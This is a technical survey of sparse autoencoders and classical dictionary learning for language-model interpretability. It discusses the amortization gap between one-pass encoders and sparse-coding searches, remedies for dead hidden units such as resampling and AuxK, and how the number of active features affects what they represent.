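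The constant α determines how close the method is to sparse coding or to an SAE. If α is zero, the encoder has no influence on the dictionary and the method is much like ordinary sparse coding. As α grows without limit, the code has to equal the encoder's output, and the method becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, which is essentially the design Anthropic used in 2023. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also tried this extreme and reported, without giving figures, that it produced good representations when the code was about as long as the input. They found that a finite α gave better features when the dictionary was highly overcomplete, as dictionaries in language-model SAEs usually are.

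They also measured the encoder's error on 20,000 natural image patches, using a dictionary of 64 directions. Compared with the codes from an exact search, the encoder's signal-to-noise ratio was 3.1 decibels, so the variance of its error was about half that of the codes. A separate encoder, trained only to imitate the exact codes, did only slightly better, at 3.2 decibels.

Such errors did not harm recognition. On Caltech 101, a standard set of labelled photographs, the encoder's features gave better accuracy than the exact codes at the same measured sparsity. The encoder was also more than 100 times faster, and more than 800 times faster at the most accurate setting. Its codes changed less from one video frame to the next. The accuracy of each coefficient matters more when someone reads the code to learn what a model represents than when a classifier uses it.

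In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) judged the 2008 encoder's predictions crude and identified two faults. Its tanh makes it hard to produce values near zero. Each unit also responds to the input independently of the others, so if two units detect edges at nearly the same angle, the encoder activates both when one would be enough.

They fixed the first fault by replacing tanh with soft thresholding, using a trainable threshold for each unit. For positive values, this is the same as a ReLU with a negative bias. The simple encoder that Gregor and LeCun tried to improve on in 2010 was therefore nearly the same as the one in 2023 SAEs.

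To fix the second fault, they built an encoder out of several ISTA steps. One such step has the form

a ← h(Wx + Sa)

where h is soft thresholding, W is Dᵀ/L and S is I − DᵀD/L. The matrix S lets an active feature suppress others that overlap with it. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, repeats this step a fixed number of times, but gradient descent chooses W, S and the thresholds. Training minimizes the squared difference between the encoder's output and the optimal code, which a slow search has computed beforehand. A sister design imitates coordinate descent, a search that updates one coefficient at a time. Gregor and LeCun found that it needed a tenth of the computation of that search to reach the same error.

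They explained that a short encoder could beat a general search only because it needed to handle inputs from the same distribution as its training data, rather than every possible input.

### When one pass is enough

A single pass does find the right features if the dictionary directions overlap little enough. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proved this for their encoder, which keeps the k largest matches between the input and the directions. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Suppose that k features are active, with strengths ranging from z₁ for the strongest to z_k for the weakest. The encoder finds the correct support, meaning the set of active features, if

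kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

The proof bounds the interference between features. Each active feature can change another feature's match by at most μz₁, so all k of them can change it by at most kμz₁. The match of an active feature is therefore at least z_k − kμz₁, and that of an inactive feature is at most kμz₁. Under the condition, the first bound is at least as large as the second.

Anthropic's main SAE had 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard result in signal processing, implies that μ is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) for any n directions in d dimensions, which is about 0.041 for a dictionary of this size. If all active features are equally strong, the right side of the condition is 0.5, and the guarantee covers at most 12 active features. If the weakest is half as strong as the strongest, it covers at most six.

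A dictionary's directions would need to be almost perfectly evenly spaced to come near that minimum. If the 4,096 directions are random, the closest pair typically has a similarity of about 0.23, so the guarantee covers only two features.

However, the condition is sufficient, not necessary. It covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and pushes in the harmful direction. Most overlaps are much smaller, and many cancel out. When 12 equally strong features in the random dictionary are active, the highest match among inactive features is typically about 0.54 and the lowest among active features about 0.76, so one pass usually finds the right 12. An SAE that exceeds the limit may therefore still work well. Makhzani and Frey inferred from an encoder's success that its dictionary had little overlap, but this doesn't follow, because an encoder can also succeed when the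 condition isn't met.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Bricken and colleagues called the SAE a weak dictionary-learning algorithm. They preferred it to the alternatives because it scales to billions of data points and because a stronger search might find features that the language model itself cannot recover. They argued that the language model certainly isn't doing exact sparse recovery, because that problem is NP-hard. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a transformer's MLP layers, which also apply a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, so they expected the two to be about equally good at recovering overlapping features.

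The argument from NP-hardness is weak, because the practical alternatives do not solve the NP-hard problem either. ISTA minimizes the L1 objective, which is convex, and LISTA approximates the result with a few layers of linear maps and thresholds. A transformer with dozens of layers could in principle do something similar.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions a search and a linear readout need to recover features. If a model has a million features and 100 are active at once, a search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. Both figures leave out constant factors. In the paper's experiments, the factor for the search was about 2, which would raise 920 to roughly 1,840. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but far too few for the linear readout. It could therefore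 hold features that a search would find but that the next layer could not read with a linear map. To find out whether a model uses such features, researchers would have to change them and see whether its output changes as expected.

### A proof that the gap exists

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU returns the right code for every input. Their theorem assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that at least two features can be active together, and that the codes are sparse enough for exact recovery to be possible.

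For example, suppose the encoder's weights equal three unit-length feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the input's dot products with these directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU returns the correct code, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each lowers the other's dot product by 0.5, and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Doubling the weights corrects this code but gives a feature that is active alone a strength of 2 instead of 1.

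The general proof follows the same lines. When feature 1 is active alone, unit 1 must return that feature's strength. When features 1 and 2 are active together, unit 1 must return the same value as before. The encoder is linear up to the ReLU, so unit 1's value in the second case is the sum of its responses to the two features, and its response to feature 2 must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so the N-by-N matrix of units' responses to features has nonzero entries along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which gives it rank N. But every response passes through only M dimensions, so the rank can be at most M. This is a contradiction, because M is less than N. The argument also applies to k-sparse and JumpReLU encoders, because they too pass on the values of active features unchanged.

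This is compatible with the guarantee from Makhzani and Frey, which covers only the support. In the example above, the encoder found the right two features but got their strengths wrong. The theorem also concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier results showing that one-pass encoders succeed with high probability on typical codes if their weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is.

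### Measuring the gap

To estimate how far one encoder pass falls short, O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial data in which 16 features shared eight dimensions and three were active at a time. They paired each true feature with a learned one and averaged the correlations across pairs to get a recovery score, where 1 is perfect.

They separated finding codes from learning the dictionary. In one experiment, they trained the encoders on the true codes. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. In another experiment, they supplied the true dictionary, and a per-sample search that started from the SAE's codes scored highest.

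When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, full sparse coding recovered the codes best, scoring over 10% higher than the others. Sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer also learned better dictionaries than the SAE, by about 10%. Running a search had helped when the dictionary was correct, but with the SAE's dictionary it scored about the same as the SAE's encoder.

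They then trained three methods on activations from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 features in 768 dimensions. At that size, the guarantee from Makhzani and Frey covers at most 14 equally strong features, but the SAE had about 36 active on average. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o write explanations for 500 features per method. A second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. They scored these predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of real activations that were predicted.

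| Method | Normalized squared error | Average active features | Units never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with one-pass encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| SAE with a hidden layer in the encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding with 100 search steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer did much better than the other two, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret because the ordinary SAE scored so poorly. With five active and five inactive examples, predicting "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67. The sparse coding features scored no better than the SAE's, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not trained sparse coding well. The only SAE they tested used an L1 penalty, and they left k-sparse and JumpReLU SAEs for later work.

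O'Neill and colleagues concluded that interpretable features do not require a simple encoder. They considered Anthropic's restriction too strict, since a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. Their experiment supports the conclusion about interpretability, at least for one layer of one small model. It doesn't resolve Anthropic's worry, because GPT-4o can explain a feature that the language model never uses, and they didn't test how changing the features affected GPT-2's output.

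"Amortization gap" has since become a common term for what an SAE loses by using a single encoder pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) uses it for SAEs trained on image models.

### Searching with an SAE's dictionary

Another option, which takes less compute, is to train an ordinary SAE, discard its encoder and search for codes with its dictionary. Lewis Smith described this method, called inference-time optimization, in April 2024 in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. He mainly wanted to judge a dictionary separately from its encoder.

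Smith used gradient pursuit, a known algorithm that starts with no active features and, at each step, adds the feature whose direction best matches the residual. It then moves all the active coefficients together in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and sets any negative ones to zero. The number of steps sets the maximum number of active features.

On a one-layer language model, Smith replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. At a given L0, the search generally preserved significantly more performance than the SAE's encoder. A random dictionary of the same size performed very badly, so the SAE had learned something useful. The search also did better than keeping the encoder's strongest features and refitting only their values, which suggests that it chose better features as well as better values.

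Part of gradient pursuit's advantage may be an artifact, because an SAE encoder produces many weak activations, which raise its L0, while gradient pursuit produces few. The two methods largely agreed on when a feature was strongly active, but their weak activations were barely correlated.

The best dictionary came from an SAE that averaged 99 active features, and it remained the best when the search used far fewer features. Smith suggested training SAEs with more active features than seems ideal for interpretation and reducing the number afterwards.

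Smith thought Anthropic's worry about overly strong methods was important but applied less to this one, because the dictionary still comes from an SAE. He inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability.

### Matching pursuit inside the SAE

Costa, Fel and colleagues went further and used gradient descent to train the dictionary through every step of the search. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes their design, MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit, a greedy search from 1993. At each step, the encoder selects the direction that best matches the residual, uses the size of the match as its coefficient and subtracts that contribution from the residual.

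They designed MP-SAE for features that form a hierarchy, such as a general category and its subtypes. Earlier work suggests that models represent general and specific features at right angles, while features at the same level can overlap. A one-pass encoder compares every direction with the whole input, whereas matching pursuit can first account for the general feature and then choose among the specific ones using what is left of the input. On artificial hierarchies, MP-SAE preserved both the overlap within levels and the separation between them, while existing SAEs did not. On vision-language models, it found meaningful features that depend on the input nonlinearly, which Costa, Fel and colleagues take as evidence that useful features need not be linearly readable. This is directly relevant to Anthropic's worry, but a feature can be meaningful to people without being one the model uses.

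Each additional step also reduces reconstruction error, so a user can change the number of active features after training. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports more accurate reconstructions and hierarchical features in small experiments on handwritten digits.

Matching pursuit never revises a coefficient, which is a disadvantage when directions overlap. Suppose two features have strengths of 1 and 0.8 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. The first step assigns the stronger feature 1.4, because it also counts the part of the weaker one that points the same way. The second step then assigns the weaker feature only 0.6. ISTA would correct both values, apart from shrinkage, because it keeps adjusting all the coefficients. It can also turn off a feature that it activated by mistake.

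A related method weakens Anthropic's argument from scale. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports dictionaries for language models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, about ten times larger than any model with an openly available SAE at the time. The method builds its dictionary greedily from the model's activations and finds codes with matching pursuit, a search method. It needed about a million tokens to match SAEs trained on hundreds of millions. Replacing the activations of Pythia models with its reconstructions worsened their predictions about as much as using SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. On Gemma 2, it worsened them substantially more than SAEs did.

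### The dictionary may be the larger problem

A search cannot find the right code if the dictionary directions are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's failure comes from its dictionary and how much from its encoder. They trained several kinds of SAE on artificial data with known features, then kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search using FISTA, a version of ISTA that adds momentum to converge faster. They also ran FISTA with the true dictionary, and with one learned by the classical method of alternating between searching for codes and updating the directions.

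The recovery scores below are for 10 active features per input and 5,000 training samples.

| Dictionary | How the codes were found | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | Mostly 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | Mostly 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the classical method | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| True dictionary | FISTA | At least 0.83 |

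Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary is the limiting factor, because replacing it made a large difference while replacing the encoder made little. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35, and classical dictionary learning did no better.

The k-sparse SAE was an exception at small scale. With 100 features, about 90% of its directions were close to the true ones, and it scored about 0.87. That result may be fragile, because the same kind of SAE leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45 in another experiment with 100 features and 10 active. The encoder was also partly responsible for some SAEs' low scores. With 5,000 features and a well-chosen penalty, FISTA raised those scores from about 0.25 to 0.4.

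The results for large dictionaries also come from very little data. If each of 5,000 samples has 10 active features out of 5,000, a feature appears only about 10 times in the training set. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested up to 100,000 samples, but only with 100 features. In that test, the classical method scored about 0.98 with just 1,000 samples, while the SAEs barely improved or got worse with more data. A shortage of data therefore does not explain why small SAEs fail, but it could explain much of the failure of large dictionaries. None of these experiments comes close to the 8 billion samples Anthropic trained on.

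They also tested combinations of features that were missing from the training data. In a toy example with three features in two dimensions, training inputs contained features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and test inputs contained features 1 and 3. An encoder with an added hidden layer of 256 units produced almost perfect codes for the familiar pairs but failed completely on the new pair, treating it as one of the familiar ones. Gregor and LeCun had warned in 2010 about inputs unlike the training data. A search does not depend on which combinations appeared in training, and FISTA with the true dictionary handled new combinations almost perfectly.

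In real language models the true features are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes for eight text-classification datasets. They compared these classifiers with ones trained on the raw activations.

| Average accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Classical dictionary learning with FISTA | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

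The difference on Pythia-70M is too small to mean much. On Gemma 2 2B, the classical method beat a k-sparse SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. It used 16,384 features, so per-sample inference is practical at that size. But the method differs from the SAE in both its dictionary and how it finds codes, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The test data also resembled the training data, so the experiment did not test new combinations of features.

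Barin-Pacela and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues report similar findings but recommend different remedies. David Klindt is an author of both papers. Both found that a search works well with the true dictionary, that it adds little to a dictionary learned by an SAE, and that sparse coding does best on small problems when it learns its own dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues recommend more powerful encoders, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a more powerful encoder can still fail on new combinations and want better ways to learn dictionaries.

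Both diagnoses could be right, because an SAE learns its dictionary from the codes its encoder produces. If those codes are wrong throughout training, the dictionary's directions adapt to the errors, and a search added afterwards has to use those directions. O'Neill and colleagues' data support this, since the encoder with a hidden layer learned a better dictionary as well as better codes. The 2008 comparison also supports it, since Kavukcuoglu and colleagues got better features from a highly overcomplete dictionary when they kept the search running during training.

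## Hidden units that never fire

A dictionary also works less well if part of it goes unused. A dead unit is a hidden unit that no training input activates, so its direction contributes nothing to any reconstruction. Researchers described this failure in the 1980s, and by 2006 they had a remedy very similar to the one Anthropic used in 2023.

### Why a dead unit stays dead

Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in it would alter the loss. When a unit is inactive on an input, a small change to its encoder weights normally leaves its activation at zero. Changing its dictionary direction has no effect either, because the decoder multiplies that direction by zero. A unit that is inactive on every input therefore gets no gradient.

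In an SAE, the L1 penalty can shrink a weak unit's activations to zero on every input. After that, no input can strengthen the unit directly, though a change elsewhere, such as in the offset c, may revive it by chance.

In a k-sparse autoencoder, a unit dies when at least k other units match every input better than it does. Suppose there are two units and k = 1, so only the unit that better matches the input is active. The encoder and decoder share their weights, and each unit's direction has length one. Unit 1 starts at (0.8, 0.6) and unit 2 at (−0.6, 0.8).

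| Input | Match with unit 1 | Match with unit 2 | Active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1 |
| B = (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| C = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1 |

Training turns unit 1 to about (0.85, 0.52), the best single direction for all three inputs, leaving a total squared error of 0.42. Unit 2 has not moved, because training updates only the unit with the larger match, and that is still unit 1 for every input. Pointing one unit along A and the other midway between B and C would cut the error to 0.04, but gradient descent can't reach this solution because unit 2 never gets an update.

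### Remedies from competitive learning

David Rumelhart and David Zipser ran into this problem in *Competitive Learning* (1986). In their networks, one unit in each group wins each input, and only that unit learns, by moving its weights a fraction of the way toward the input. They trained some of the networks on letters drawn on a 7-by-14 grid. Many points on the grid were always blank, and a unit that started with most of its weight on those points might never win, and so never learn.

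Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies. In "leaky learning", the losing units also move toward the input, but at a tenth of the winner's rate. The other remedy gives each unit a threshold that falls when the unit loses and rises when it wins. The two methods gave similar results, though Rumelhart and Zipser warned that changing thresholds might distort the learning somewhat.

The threshold method led to the "conscience" that DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, proposed in 1988. The algorithm keeps a running estimate pᵢ of how often each unit wins. With N units and a constant C, the winner is the unit with the smallest value of

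‖wᵢ − x‖² − C(1/N − pᵢ)

The first term is the squared distance from the unit's weights to the input. The second term favors units that win less than their equal share and penalizes those that win more.

DeSieno tested this with 15 units and one-dimensional inputs concentrated near zero. In some runs with ordinary competitive learning, several units never won. At a learning rate of 0.03, the units were still badly distributed after 32,000 inputs, but with a conscience they won about equally often after 3,200. When no inputs fell between 0.2 and 0.4, ordinary competitive learning moved only one unit across the gap, and that unit then won every input on the far side.

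Dead units became standard teaching material. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College in 2003 cover them under the heading "'Dead' Units / Starvation".

### Replacing unused directions

K-SVD alternates between finding a sparse code for every example and updating the dictionary one direction at a time. It fits each direction to the examples that use it, so it has no data for updating a direction that no example uses.

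In *K-SVD*, Aharon et al. (2006) replaced any direction that too few examples used with the example that the rest of the dictionary represented worst, scaled to length one. They did the same when two directions were nearly identical. They reported that replacing unused directions was very effective at avoiding poor local solutions and overfitting.

In the two-unit example, A has the largest error, 0.27, so the rule would move unit 2 to (1, 0), where it wins A. Unit 1 would then represent only B and C and settle midway between them, which is the solution that gradient descent could not reach.

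In *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, Paul Irofti later measured how much the choice of replacement matters. Irofti trained dictionaries on 2,048 image patches, with at most eight active directions per patch, and averaged the results over ten runs. The results below are for K-SVD with 512 directions.

| Treatment of unused directions | Root mean square error |
|---|---|
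| Leave them alone | 0.0257 |
| Replace them with random directions | 0.0177 |
| Replace each with the worst-represented patch during the update | 0.0123 |
| Replace them all with the worst-represented patches after the update | 0.0110 |

An unused direction never came back into use on its own. The errors were measured on the same patches that trained the dictionaries. This favors replacing unused directions with patches, because a patch copied into the dictionary can be reconstructed without error. For one of the four algorithms that Irofti tested, replacement during the update slightly increased the error in the larger dictionaries.

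### Starting with a large k

Makhzani and Frey described "dead" hidden units in their k-sparse autoencoder in 2013. With a small k, such as 15 on images of handwritten digits, the network assigned units to groups of training images in the first few passes through the data. In later passes, it kept choosing and strengthening the same units, while the others got no gradient.

To solve this, they started with k = 100, which was large enough to train every unit, reduced it linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and kept it there for the second half. In the two-unit example, starting with k = 2 would train both units on every input.

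Another approach controls how often each unit fires across the data, a property called lifetime sparsity. Makhzani and Frey cite penalties from 2007 and 2009 that push each unit's average activity toward a target. Such a penalty discourages units from firing too little or too much, but it doesn't guarantee that any single input has a sparse code.

*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), by the same two researchers, enforces the target directly. For each unit, the network keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed percentage, and sets the rest to zero. At 5% and a batch of 100, each unit keeps its five largest activations and learns from the inputs that produced them. A ReLU unit can learn this way only if it has positive activations in the batch.

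Both this rule and the conscience would need changes to suit language models, because they push all units toward firing equally often. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Anthropic's training data, or about 11 in a batch of 8,192. If a rule made every unit fire on 1% of tokens, an Arabic feature would fire on 82 tokens in that batch, and usually at least 70 of them would be in other scripts.

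### Counting dead units to choose the settings

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge treated dead units as useful information in their 2022 report for Conjecture. They called dead units a classic problem with ReLU networks.

In their artificial data, dead units appeared when the dictionary was too large or the L1 coefficient too high, but almost never when the dictionary had no more features than the data. The largest dictionary and highest L1 coefficient that together produced no dead units fell within the range that recovered the true features best. The three researchers therefore suggested that counting dead units might help choose both settings for a real model.

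This test is imperfect because units also die for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead units depended on the learning rate, the batch size, the optimizer, the length of training and how repetitive the data were. In the two-unit example, a unit dies even though representing the data requires both. A high count may mean that the dictionary is too large, or just that training went badly.

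### Anthropic's resampling procedure

Bricken and colleagues revived dead units by "neuron resampling":

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the units that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. With 8,192 inputs per step, such a unit has been silent for about 102 million inputs.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with twice the loss is four times as likely to be chosen.
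4. For each dead unit, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and use it as the unit's new dictionary direction.
5. Point the unit's encoder weights in the same direction, with a length equal to 0.2 times the average for living units, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset the values that the optimizer, Adam, has stored for every changed weight and bias.

Training lasted a million steps, so all the resampling took place in the first tenth. In the two-unit example with squared error as the loss, step 3 would choose A with a probability of 79%, C with 21% and B with 0.1%.

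The short encoder weights make a revived unit fire only weakly at first, which limits its interference with the rest of the network. The loss still jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. Resampling did better than leaving dead units alone or giving them random weights. Replacing them with badly represented examples had also done better in most of Irofti's tests.

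| | K-SVD rule (2006) | Neuron resampling (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Which directions it replaces | Those that too few examples use, and near-duplicates | Those whose units have not fired for 12,500 steps |
| New direction | A badly represented example, scaled to length one | The same |
| Choice of example | The worst one | Random, weighted by squared loss |
| How it measures the error | Without the direction it will replace | With the whole SAE, to which dead units contribute nothing |
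| Encoder | None, since a search finds the codes | New direction, reduced length and zero bias |
| Optimizer | Nothing to reset | Resets Adam's stored values |

K-SVD and resampling both replace an unused direction with a copy of an example that the dictionary represents badly. Most of what Bricken and colleagues added deals with the encoder and the optimizer, which K-SVD doesn't have. Random selection is a more general change that spreads the new directions over many badly represented inputs, whereas always taking the worst ones could fill the dictionary with outliers. Resampling has no equivalent of the K-SVD rule for near-duplicates.

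### Units that are almost dead

A count of dead units leaves out those that fire too rarely to be of much use. Bricken and colleagues plotted how frequently each feature fired and often found two groups. In one run, the main group peaked at about one token in 100,000 and the "ultralow density" group at about one in 10 million. Almost all the features in the main group were interpretable, but almost none in the ultralow density group were. More of the ultralow density features died with longer training, and Bricken and colleagues took the group to be an artifact of training the SAE.

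Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work on another one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with the Anthropic paper. Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction, and 95% fired together on one input. The same direction appeared when Nanda trained again from different random starts. Forcing the SAE to avoid that direction produced a similar group with a new shared direction.

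A simple frequency cutoff can't separate the two groups reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that a feature active on less than 0.01% of inputs may count as dead, though the threshold should vary. In the Anthropic run above, that cutoff would have discarded many of the interpretable features, whose firing rates peaked at about 0.001%.

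### Training dead units on the remaining error

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton at Anthropic proposed "ghost gradients" as an alternative to resampling. The method makes a second pass that uses only the dead units and replaces their ReLU with an exponential function, whose output and slope are never zero. An extra loss term trains the output of this pass to match the error left by the live units. This gives dead units a gradient at every step instead of a sudden reset.

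Gao and colleagues used a similar extra loss, AuxK, in their k-sparse SAEs. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied it to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. They counted a unit as dead if it had not been among the k strongest for the past 5 million inputs. For each input, they took the 512 dead units with the highest values and used them to reconstruct the error x − x̂. Writing ê for that reconstruction, they added this term to the loss:

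β‖(x − x̂) − ê‖, with β = 1/32

AuxK resembles leaky learning because units that lose the competition still learn, but with a smaller weight. Leaky learning, however, pulls every losing unit toward every input, and DeSieno criticized it for drawing the units toward the average of the data. AuxK trains only the dead units, and only on the part of the input that the live units don't reconstruct. By contrast, the K-SVD rule and resampling copy the whole input, including the part that other directions already represent.

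Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units died without countermeasures. With them, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million units. The reduction can't be attributed to their auxiliary loss, AuxK, alone, because they also started each unit's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights.

### Large dictionaries and low k in 2025 and 2026

AuxK works less well when k is small and the dictionary is large. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 features and k from 16 to 256. Dead units took much longer to revive in the sparser SAEs, especially those with large dictionaries, and some units never revived. At low k, a larger dictionary did not measurably reduce the error on held-out data, possibly because so many of its units were dead.

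The type of activation also makes a large difference. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compares SAEs trained on two kinds of activation in Llama-3.1-8B: the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. These are the results for layer 7:

| Features in the SAE | Dead, attention output | Living, attention output | Dead, residual stream | Living, residual stream |
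|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 84.8% | About 2,500 | 1.6% | About 16,100 |
| 32,768 | 90.3% | About 3,200 | 6.7% | About 30,600 |
| 65,536 | 94.0% | About 3,900 | 17.1% | About 54,300 |

Adding 49,152 features to the smallest attention SAE produced only about 1,400 more living ones. The paper connects this to the lower effective dimension of attention outputs, which is about 2,350, compared with 3,660 for the residual stream. The correlation held across the settings tested, but effective dimension differs much less than the number of living features does, so dimension alone is unlikely to explain the difference in living features.

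*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the same SAE design, with the same settings and auxiliary losses, had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. It attributes the deaths to activation dimensions whose average is large compared with their variation. These dimensions add nearly the same vector m to every input, which shifts the match of a unit with weights w by a constant, w · m. If w points away from m, the unit's value can be negative for every input before training begins. Subtracting a good estimate of m first should remove most of this shift. Bricken and colleagues did something similar by starting the offset c at the geometric median of the data.

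Another possible cause is the length of the activation vectors. An ordinary encoder gives higher values to longer inputs, even if they point in the same direction as shorter ones. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) instead scores features by the cosine of their angle with the input. It compares SAEs trained on 50 million tokens from layer 27 of Qwen3-8B:

| SAE | Features | k | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
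| Standard | 16,000 | 80 | 77.4% |
| Standard | 49,000 | 80 | 89.4% |
| Standard | 49,000 | 240 | 31.2% |
| Cosine scoring | 16,000 | 80 | 28.2% |

At the same size and k, cosine scoring kept more than three times as many features alive and explained more of the variance. Most of the dead units in the smaller standard SAE were therefore usable with a different encoder. The paper concludes that the scoring function caused the dead units, not the size of the dictionary. But tripling k also cut the dead share of the larger SAE from 89% to 31%, so part of the cause is strong competition to be among the few active units, as Makhzani and Frey had said. Training also used only 50 million tokens, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion, and some of these units might have revived later.

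Newer methods try to prevent units from dying. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of features were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Constraining the weights during training reduced that share to nearly zero without resampling or an extra loss. It also reduced dead features in k-sparse SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma.

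## How many features should be active at once

A larger k keeps more hidden units alive but also changes what they represent. Makhzani and Frey showed this in 2013 on images of handwritten digits, where they could compare values of k by a classifier's accuracy. An SAE for a language model usually has no labelled task for making this comparison, and researchers have not agreed on another way to choose k.

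### The k-sparse autoencoder

For each training input x, the algorithm of Makhzani and Frey works as follows:

1. Compute each unit's match with the input, z = Dᵀx + b. The encoder's weights are the dictionary directions themselves.
2. Keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. This gives the code a.
3. Reconstruct the input as x̂ = Da + c.
4. Adjust the weights and biases by gradient descent to reduce ‖x − x̂‖², passing the gradient only through the k active units.

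The network is linear except for the selection in step 2. Makhzani and Frey derived it from a search algorithm that alternates between selecting k directions and solving for their best coefficients. Their network selects the directions only once and takes a gradient step instead of solving for the coefficients exactly.

### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Makhzani and Frey trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and allowed only k units to be active for each digit. At k = 100, the learned directions were very local. At k = 40, fewer units had to reconstruct each digit, so the directions became longer strokes. At k = 10, they were too global and no longer divided the digits into parts.

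The two researchers tested how useful the features were by freezing them and training a logistic regression classifier on the codes. They did the same with NORB, a set of photographs of toys, using 4,000 hidden units.

| Images | k | Share of units active in training | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 4% | 1.54% |
| MNIST | 25 | 2.5% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 10 | 1% | 2.10% |
| NORB | 200 | 5% | 10.4% |
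| NORB | 150 | 3.75% | 8.6% |
| NORB | 75 | 1.9% | 9.5% |

The middle value did best on both datasets. It also beat the other unsupervised methods in the comparison, including an autoencoder trained to remove noise, which had error rates of 1.95% and 9.5%.

Makhzani and Frey considered the features learned with k = 100 too primitive for a linear classifier to combine, though they gave no error rate for them. They thought these features could still be useful for pretraining a deep network, which has further layers to combine them. The best k therefore depended on the data and the purpose of the features.

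### More active units after training

Makhzani and Frey gave the classifier more active units than the network had used in training. They kept the αk largest values instead of the k largest, and chose α on validation images. The best MNIST network used 25 active units in training and 75 for the classifier (α = 3), and the best NORB network used 150 in training and 300 for the classifier (α = 2).

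They described the benefit as slight and related it to earlier findings that the best encoding for classification often differs from the one used to train the dictionary. K-means clustering, for example, assigns each point to a single cluster, but softer assignments had given better classification.

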